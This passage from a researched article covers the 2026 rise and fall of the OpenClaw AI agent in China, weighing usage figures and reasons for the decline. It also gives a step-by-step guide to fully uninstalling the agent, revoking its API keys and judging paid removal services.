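Those downloads peaked in mid-March at just over 1.5 million a week from npm, according to *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Even nine weeks at that rate would give only about 14 million, and many downloads were updates, since OpenClaw released a new stable version about every two days. npm's count misses Chinese mirrors, hosted versions and one-click packages, so 20 million users is not impossible, but millions of them would have to have come through those routes.

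Tencent's figure of more than 100,000 customers on Lighthouse by about 10 March is more reliable, because a company can count its own servers, but it covers only how many people started. *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), a commentary on the news portal ifeng, makes the less reliable claim that QClaw had several million users after one week of internal testing. QClaw required an invitation code until 20 March, so either Tencent gave out very many codes or the commentator included people who joined later.

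Token use also boomed, though it is unclear how much of the increase came from OpenClaw. Huanqiu cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. Average weekly use in the six weeks to 9 March was 98 percent higher than in the previous six weeks. In the week of 9 to 15 February, Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models 2.94 trillion, the first time Chinese models had led. These totals group models by country of origin, so a programmer in Berlin who uses Kimi adds to the Chinese total.

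OpenRouter also handles only a small share of the market. Interesse reports in *China's Agentic AI Boom* that daily token use in China rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion by March. Chinese models on OpenRouter averaged 0.6 trillion tokens a day in that February week, about half a percent of the national figure.

China's national token total is a better measure of demand for computing, but it covers every kind of AI use and is a poor way to count people. Token use can also rise a lot without anyone finding an agent useful. About eight million agents running only half-hourly checks with long histories would use the extra 40 trillion tokens a day, though there were probably far fewer agents than that.

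A Baidu engineer told Huanqiu in March that people and companies were trying to put OpenClaw to productive use, but that most were still installing it and trying it out.

### The decline by September

Huanqiu's article of 13 March, a week after the queue outside Tencent, mentions a trending hashtag about the first "lobster raisers" already uninstalling OpenClaw. A hashtag can trend because people find it funny, so this is better evidence of a change in mood than of how many people stopped using it.

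*可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, reports that search interest in OpenClaw on Google Trends peaked in March, dropped sharply from April and was close to zero by mid-July. The figures are relative to the March peak, and people who have already installed a program have little reason to search for it. China also blocks Google, so the figures mostly describe other countries, although the site used them to explain why people in China no longer heard about OpenClaw.

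Huxiu's figures, published on 1 September, are more varied, and they all fell:

- Visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page went from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million.
- New stars went from 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week in late August, a drop of 98 percent.
- Weekly npm downloads returned to their level before the craze.

None of these measures is specific to China. Stars record new attention, and each person can give only one, so new stars must eventually decline even if every user stays. Downloads are the best of the three measures, but they exaggerate the decline. Existing users had nothing new to download because OpenClaw had gone nearly seven weeks without a stable release while its developers prepared version 2.0. Even so, the fall in downloads to their level before the craze is hard to explain without a large loss of active installations.

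Some of that loss had little to do with Chinese beginners. Huxiu reports that Anthropic stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, which doubled costs for those who switched to paying by the token. Steinberger admitted that relying so heavily on Anthropic's models had been a mistake. Hermes Agent, an open-source rival, was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week by late August, about eleven times as many as OpenClaw.

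The evidence on China itself comes from *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. By 1 September the United States had more deployed copies of OpenClaw than China, reversing the position reported in March. The article quotes a Chinese technology outlet that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past" and blamed its decline on the difficulty of getting started and the cost of tokens.

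The reversal shows that China lost its lead, which could result from growth in America or decline in China. Chinese users may also have moved to other companies' agents, which such a count could miss. Given the fall in downloads, a real decline in China is the most likely explanation, but the evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on it.

On 24 September Tencent announced that it would shut down QClaw at midnight on 24 December. TMTPost's *小龙虾，散场了* (2026) reports that Tencent closed registration at once and stopped selling and renewing subscriptions. Its author saw hardly anyone on WeChat share the news. Users can move their conversations to WorkBuddy and get refunds on paid plans.

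The ifeng commentary gives two reasons for QClaw's closure. Many users tried it, lost interest and left it unopened on their computers, and those who stayed were hard to charge because they had come for a free product. WorkBuddy had office customers who were more likely to pay. The commentary gives no retention figures, and Tencent cited only a change in business plans. Because the two products overlapped, Tencent might have closed one of them anyway.

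People still used AI agents after interest in OpenClaw faded. Baidu's DuMate was growing fast in July, when search interest in OpenClaw had nearly vanished. Nobody has shown how many DuMate users had used OpenClaw in March.

### Was setup the barrier, or the lack of a task?

Xiong argues that the real bottleneck was how hard OpenClaw was to install, and cites Zou Hao's seven hours as an example. Another is Liang'e, a 29-year-old content marketer who never managed to install the open-source version and switched to LobsterAI, a ready-made package from the internet company NetEase Youdao. People like them wanted an agent enough to keep trying but struggled with the terminal.

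Kuai Keji's explanation of the decline partly supports this. OpenClaw became much easier to use after it got a desktop app and native Windows support, but by then Chinese companies were selling agents with the model included. On this view, people left OpenClaw because it was harder to use than its rivals, and they may have kept using agents.

The opposing view is that most people had nothing suitable for an agent to do. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times in April that much of the excitement was fear of missing out. She also took the queues as a sign that OpenClaw was still a tool for technical people, because everyone else needed help with it. Easier installation would solve the problem for people who found OpenClaw too technical, but it would make almost no difference to those who wanted it only for fear of missing out.

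Lasting use seems to have depended more on whether people needed OpenClaw than on how easy it was to set up, though the evidence is only moderate. From March, AutoClaw and QClaw needed little more than a login, so they should have kept their users if installation had been the main obstacle. QClaw had the easiest setup Tencent could devise and a connection to WeChat, but it is closing after nine months. The products that Tencent and Baidu kept developing were aimed at offices, where people already have reports to write and spreadsheets to fill in. The evidence is not stronger because QClaw's closure was also a choice about where Tencent could earn money.

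The people who sold installations told Hao that many customers had no use in mind. This is stronger evidence, because admitting it did not help their business. A-Li, who got her copy from a friend, had no use for it either.

Zhang's case fits neither explanation well. He had set the agent up, but it did not do what he had hoped. The ifeng commentary describes this problem in general terms: agents like OpenClaw handle fixed, standard tasks well but can fail when a web page or a document's format changes, and many users spent longer fixing the automation than the job would have taken by hand. These users needed a more reliable agent, which a better model or a well-made skill might have given them but an easier installer could not.

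Setup was therefore probably the main barrier to trying OpenClaw, at least until the packages arrived, but it does not explain why so many people lost interest after installing it. A better explanation is that they had no suitable task for it, which also explains much of the complaint about token costs. A trader has little reason to complain about paying half a yuan to save an hour's work, but someone who asks an agent about the weather is paying for an answer that a phone gives for free.

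## Removing OpenClaw, alone or with paid help

When people lost interest in OpenClaw and stopped sending it messages, its background program, the Gateway, kept running and could go on making paid calls to the model every half hour. Others wanted to remove it because of a large bill or an official warning. According to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, Bloomberg reported that some employees who used OpenClaw at work had to tell their supervisors and uninstall it if necessary.

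A copy of OpenClaw installed from the terminal consists of a command-line program, a background service that starts the Gateway, and a folder of settings and data. It usually has no icon to drag to the Trash, and deleting the program leaves the service and folder behind.

### The official procedure

The quickest way to remove OpenClaw is to type `openclaw uninstall`, which opens a menu with four items: the Gateway service, the settings and stored data, the workspace (the folder for the agent's own files, including its memory notes), and the Mac app. The command-line program is not on the menu, according to OpenClaw's *Uninstall CLI*, so the user has to remove it separately.

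The effect of pressing Enter without reading the uninstall menu changed during 2026. *OpenClaw 卸载不完全?* (2026), a guide the blogger 肥晨 published on Tencent Cloud's developer site on 11 March, shows the first three items already ticked. OpenClaw's July documentation describes the same default. With those items ticked, pressing Enter deleted the agent's memory. By October only the Gateway service was ticked, so pressing Enter stopped the agent but left the API key on the disk.

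Anyone who might want the agent back should save its data before removing it. The command `openclaw backup create` makes a copy that OpenClaw can restore. OpenClaw added the command on 8 March (OpenClaw, 2026), so people who had installed the software just before then had to update it or copy the folder by hand. The backup probably contains the API key, so it should not go into a shared folder.

The full procedure, based on the October version of OpenClaw's *Uninstall* page, is as follows:

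1. Type `openclaw uninstall --dry-run --all` for a preview. It lists what the uninstaller would remove and deletes nothing.
2. Stop the Gateway with `openclaw gateway stop`. This also deletes nothing, and the Gateway can start again at the next login.
3. Remove the background service with `openclaw gateway uninstall`. This deletes the entry that tells the computer to start the Gateway automatically.
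4. Move the workspace somewhere else if it is worth keeping, then delete the settings and stored data. They are in a folder called `.openclaw` inside the user's home folder.
5. Delete the workspace as well if it is in a different place and nobody needs it.
6. Remove the command-line program. After a standard installation, the command is `npm rm -g openclaw`.
7. On a Mac, delete the OpenClaw app from the Applications folder if there is one.

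The official Mac command for the fourth step uses `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder immediately instead of moving it to the Trash. A stray space in the folder's name can make it delete something else, possibly the whole home folder. Beginners are safer doing this step with the mouse. Pressing Command, Shift and the full stop key shows hidden folders in Finder, and the user can then drag `.openclaw` to the Trash.

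Meta Intelligence, a consultancy that tested removal on Windows in February, reported that this folder held conversation history, login details, scheduled tasks, data for the Telegram bot and the main settings file, `openclaw.json`, which contained the API keys. The folder also held four older copies of the settings file. An owner who only erases the key from `openclaw.json` may therefore leave it in one of the copies.

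The workspace is easy to delete by accident because it is normally inside the `.openclaw` folder. The built-in uninstaller keeps the workspace unless the user selects it for removal, but deleting the folder by hand deletes the workspace too. In May, OpenClaw's instructions still listed deleting the workspace as an optional step after deleting the folder, so readers who skipped that step to keep the agent's memory had already deleted it. The July version of the instructions added a warning, and the October version puts the choice of whether to keep the workspace before the step that deletes the folder.

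### Deleting the program first

The usual mistake is to start with the sixth step, running `npm rm -g openclaw`, which deletes OpenClaw's files but does not stop a Gateway that is already running in memory. In Meta Intelligence's test, the command removed 682 packages in seven seconds and left the Gateway running. A user who knows that OpenClaw came from npm sees the command succeed and assumes that the removal is complete.

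The agent may then still answer in Feishu and use tokens, even though typing `openclaw` produces an error. *OpenClaw 彻底卸载指南*, a removal guide on the Chinese programmers' site jishuzhan.net, describes the leftover service as a zombie that revives when the computer restarts. That is probably an exaggeration if the program's files are gone. Meta Intelligence found that Windows kept trying to start the missing program and recorded an error each time. The greater risk comes in the hours or days before the restart, when the old Gateway may still be working.

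On a Mac, `lsof -i :18789` shows whether a program is using the Gateway's port, and `launchctl list | grep openclaw` checks for the service. If the service is still there, `launchctl bootout gui/$UID/ai.openclaw.gateway` stops it. The user then has to run `rm -f ~/Library/LaunchAgents/ai.openclaw.gateway.plist` to delete the file that starts it at login. Very early copies may use a different service name. A February copy of OpenClaw's documentation calls the service `bot.molt.gateway`, after the software's previous name, so a search for "openclaw" would miss it but a search for "molt" would find it.

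Windows users should open PowerShell as an administrator. The command `netstat -ano | findstr 18789` shows any program on the port, with its process number in the last column. Typing `taskkill /F /PID` followed by that number stops it. The next command removes the scheduled task that starts the Gateway:

```
Unregister-ScheduledTask -TaskName "OpenClaw Gateway" -Confirm:$false
```

Windows can refuse to delete OpenClaw's scheduled task unless the command runs with administrator rights. Meta Intelligence followed the steps in the right order from an ordinary PowerShell window and still got the message "Gateway service still loaded after uninstall". OpenClaw had deleted the script but not the task. The February copy of the official documentation had a short section on removal from Windows, though Meta Intelligence complained that there were no such instructions. Even the May version does not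 mention administrator rights.

OpenClaw's Gateway runs inside Node.js, so the Windows list of running programs shows it as `node.exe`. Two free removal guides, including Meta Intelligence's, suggest searching that list for "openclaw", but the search can find nothing while the Gateway is still running. Checking the Gateway's port is a better test.

People who followed OpenClaw's February advice and installed it under WSL2 have the service inside Linux, so the Windows task list doesn't show it. To stop and disable it, they need to open the Linux terminal and type `systemctl --user disable --now openclaw-gateway.service`.

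Someone who deleted the program too early but still has Node.js can run `npx -y openclaw uninstall --all --yes --non-interactive`, which downloads OpenClaw again and runs its uninstaller. The command also deletes the workspace, without a confirmation prompt, so any backup has to be made first. The October version of the uninstaller does not delete settings or the workspace if it cannot stop the service, so a half-finished removal does not destroy the data while the Gateway is still running.

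### Extra profiles and rented servers

OpenClaw can keep several profiles on one computer, each with its own settings and data. A profile called "test" has the folder `.openclaw-test` and may have its own background service, called `ai.openclaw.test` on a Mac and `OpenClaw Gateway (test)` on Windows. Deleting the `.openclaw` folder does not remove them. Most beginners never created a second profile, but a technician might have made one while trying to get the agent working.

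A laptop can also control a Gateway on another machine. The settings and stored data are then on that machine, so the owner has to stop the Gateway, remove its service and delete the data there.

It is usually easier to get rid of a whole rented server than to remove OpenClaw from it. *卸载与删除* (2026) ("Uninstalling and Deleting"), a free Chinese guide dated 4 March, gives two choices for Tencent Cloud's Lighthouse. Reinstalling the server with a different system erases OpenClaw, but the customer keeps paying rent. Choosing "destroy/return" in Tencent's control panel ends the rental. The guide warns that Tencent may not refund the full price and that the data is lost unless the customer has made a backup or a snapshot, a saved copy of the server. Someone who rented a server only for OpenClaw would normally want to end the rental.

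Removing OpenClaw from a container takes one more step, because Docker, the most common container software, can keep a program's data in a separate "volume" that remains after the user deletes the container. The user can list the volumes with `docker volume ls` and then delete OpenClaw's by name. The guide also includes `docker volume prune`, a general clean-up command that can delete other programs' unused data.

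### What deleting the files does not cancel

Deleting every file from the computer does not affect accounts with other companies. The AI company will still accept the API key from anyone who has a copy, and the bot will still be registered with Feishu.

| What remains | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|
| API key | Delete it on the AI company's developer site |
| Model subscription | Cancel it or turn off automatic renewal |
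| Access to email, calendars and other services | Withdraw the permission in each service's account settings, and change any password the agent knew |
| Feishu bot | Disable or delete the enterprise app on Feishu's developer site |
| Rented server | Return it through the cloud company's control panel |

In *How to Uninstall OpenClaw Without Leaving a Trace*, Ivy Chen (2026) advises listing these accounts before deleting anything. This helps because the settings folder may be the owner's only record of what the agent could access. If an unexplained bill is growing, the owner should delete the key before doing anything else.

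The jishuzhan.net guide recommends cancelling keys even after a thorough removal, since copies may survive in a backup or in the terminal's command history. Versions older than 2026.1.29 had the flaw that exposed the Gateway's password. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* advises people who visited untrusted sites while running one of those versions to replace their tokens and other login details. Uninstalling the old version cannot recover anything an attacker has already copied.

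Customers who use an installer's API key cannot cancel it themselves, but they can stop paying and delete the settings. OpenClaw's uninstaller leaves behind the remote-control program from a remote installation and any malware from a fake skill, so the owner has to remove those separately.

### Packages that leave data behind

One-click packages have ordinary uninstallers, but these can leave data behind. The Windows uninstaller for ClickClaw, a free package that includes OpenClaw and Node.js, deletes ClickClaw's own data only if the user ticks a box that is unticked by default.

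Even with the box ticked, uninstalling never deletes `.openclaw`, the folder with OpenClaw's settings and login details, according to ClickClaw's documentation. This makes sense because the folder might belong to another copy of OpenClaw that the user installed separately and wants to keep. But a beginner who has only used ClickClaw has no other copy and may not know the folder exists. They would have to delete it themselves, which on Windows they can do by typing `%USERPROFILE%` into the address bar of a file window and deleting `.openclaw` from the folder that opens.

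QClaw's users will have a similar job when the service closes in December. According to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026), they can save their settings, memories, agent personas and chat records before then, and download backups until 24 March 2027. Tencent will then delete user data, except what the law requires it to keep. This covers only the data Tencent holds, so users still have to uninstall the app and check their own computers for the `.qclaw` folder.

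### Paying for removal

Paid removal appeared on Chinese marketplaces by 10 March, four days after the queue outside Tencent. Guiyang Evening News found a seller in Shanghai who charged 299 yuan for a visit within the city and 199 yuan for a remote session, and promised "safe and thorough" removal with no residue. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) described advertisements for home or remote removal at a "limited-time special price" of 299 yuan that also promised no leftover files. People online joked that sellers were making money from the same software twice, first by installing it and then by removing it.

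| Offer | Price in yuan | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Remote removal, Shanghai seller | 199 | Guiyang Evening News, 11 March |
| Home visit, same seller | 299 | Guiyang Evening News, 11 March |
| Home or remote removal, "special price" | 299 | City News Service, 11 March |
| Range of removal quotes | 29.9–299 | Xinmin Weekly, 23 March |
| Range on social media | 100–500 | KrASIA, late March |

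City News Service called removal cheaper and simpler than installation. The price claim mostly holds for home visits, where removal cost 299 yuan and installation usually cost 500, although KrASIA reports that some sellers charged 299 for either job. But the Shanghai seller charged 199 yuan for remote removal, two to four times the usual 50 to 100 yuan for remote installation, even though removal requires no model account, new API key or Feishu bot.

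Removal is also "simpler" mainly for someone who can use a terminal. A technician could run the uninstaller, delete the program and check the port in perhaps ten minutes. Customers who had paid for installation to avoid typing commands now had to type some, or at least find a hidden folder. They had probably never heard of the Gateway, and a failed removal could look exactly like a successful one. A worried retiree might understandably pay 30 yuan for help, but much of a 299-yuan fee was for travel and reassurance.

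Paying for removal also gave another stranger control of a computer that still held the customer's API keys. Cancelling the keys first made this much less risky.

#### How many people bought it

The evidence for a large removal business is weak. Cao and Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu on 12 March. One seller they looked at, the Shanghai-based "Mojito lime water", charged 299 yuan and had completed more than ten sales.

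Ten sales at that price come to 2,990 yuan. A week earlier, some installation shops already showed more than 1,000 sales each, and Feng Qingyang's business alone eventually handled about 7,000 installations. A seller can post a removal listing in a few minutes at almost no cost, so a page full of listings shows how many people hoped to sell the service, and a search can trend because people read a funny news story.

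Retelling in the press made the market for paid removal look bigger. ForkLog's *Paid Service for Removing OpenClaw Gains Popularity in China* credits the South China Morning Post but changes "more than ten" sales to "dozens". The Shanghai seller in Guiyang Evening News may be the seller called "mojito lime water", since the city and price match. If so, two of the reports behind the 299-yuan figure describe the same person's listing.

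Ten sales in the first few days is a fair number for one person travelling across Shanghai. The seller may have done much better later in March, and any sales on Xiaohongshu would not appear in a Xianyu record. But Xinmin Weekly and KrASIA, which both wrote about removal later that month, give no sales figures. Paid removal was probably a real but small business, and reporters probably noticed it because it made a good follow-up story to paid installation.

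Paid removal probably had few buyers, for practical reasons. Someone bored with the agent could leave it alone, as A-Li did. Someone with a hosted version had nothing to uninstall, and someone with a programmer friend could ask for help. The likely buyers were people with a local copy who were worried enough to want it gone immediately and could not remove it themselves.

NBC News's *In China, a rush to 'raise lobsters' quickly leads to second thoughts* describes a user named Hu who uninstalled OpenClaw after a few days, then reinstalled it after seeing how quickly its developers were updating it. Another user, Lei, felt reluctant to "kill" an agent that had a name and remembered their conversations. Lei took that reluctance as a sign of how risky the software was and quickly uninstalled it.

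#### Free guides and other tools

Free instructions were available before the paid listings. The Chinese guide of 4 March, which covers Mac, Windows, Linux, containers and cloud servers, appeared six days before Guiyang Evening News found the Shanghai seller. 肥晨's guide is easier for a beginner because it shows the uninstaller's menu and which key to press. Some of its roughly 15,500 views surely came from people who were just curious, but the figure suggests that free help reached far more people than mojito lime water did.

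The free guides also had faults. 肥晨 treats removal as complete once the computer no longer recognises the `openclaw` command. But the computer also stops recognising the command when someone deletes the program first and leaves the Gateway running. One method in the guide deletes only the two small files that start the command, so it would pass this test with most of OpenClaw still on the disk.

ClawHub's *Uninstaller* is a free skill that lets the agent remove itself. The user sends "uninstall" through a chat app and confirms. About 15 seconds later, the Gateway stops and a script deletes the files. The skill's volunteer maintainers stress that nobody needs to pay for removal. By default, the script first copies everything, including login details, to a new backup folder, which the user also has to delete. The skill does not work on OpenClaw installed directly on Windows.

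ClawHub's security scan flagged an earlier version of the skill as suspicious. The flag does not prove the skill was malicious, since any script that stops services and deletes folders behaves a bit like malware. But a beginner cannot easily tell a harmless script from a malicious one, and the official uninstaller does the same job without adding another person's code.

Mac owners who wanted to avoid the terminal could also buy OpenClawUninstaller, a program that searches for OpenClaw's files and services and shows the user what it finds before removing anything. It suits this problem better than a home visit, though the user still has to trust an unfamiliar developer with access to the disk.

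### Checking that OpenClaw is gone

The following checks work whether the owner removed OpenClaw alone or paid someone to do it. It is best to restart the computer first, because a leftover service may start again at login. The owner should run the Linux version of these checks inside WSL2 if OpenClaw was installed there.

- **The command:** in a new terminal window, `openclaw --version` should produce an error saying that the computer cannot find the command.
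- **The port:** `lsof -i :18789` on a Mac or `netstat -ano | findstr 18789` on Windows should show nothing. If the owner had changed the Gateway's port, the new number goes in its place.
- **The service:** on a Mac, `launchctl list | grep -E "openclaw|molt"` should show nothing. On Windows, Task Scheduler should have no entry beginning with "OpenClaw Gateway".
- **The folders:** the home folder should contain nothing whose name begins with `.openclaw`, apart from a backup the owner meant to keep. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, warns that very early copies can also leave a folder called `.clawdbot`.
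- **The accounts:** the old API key should no longer appear as active on the AI company's site, the Feishu bot should not answer, and the cloud company should list no server that the owner is still paying for.
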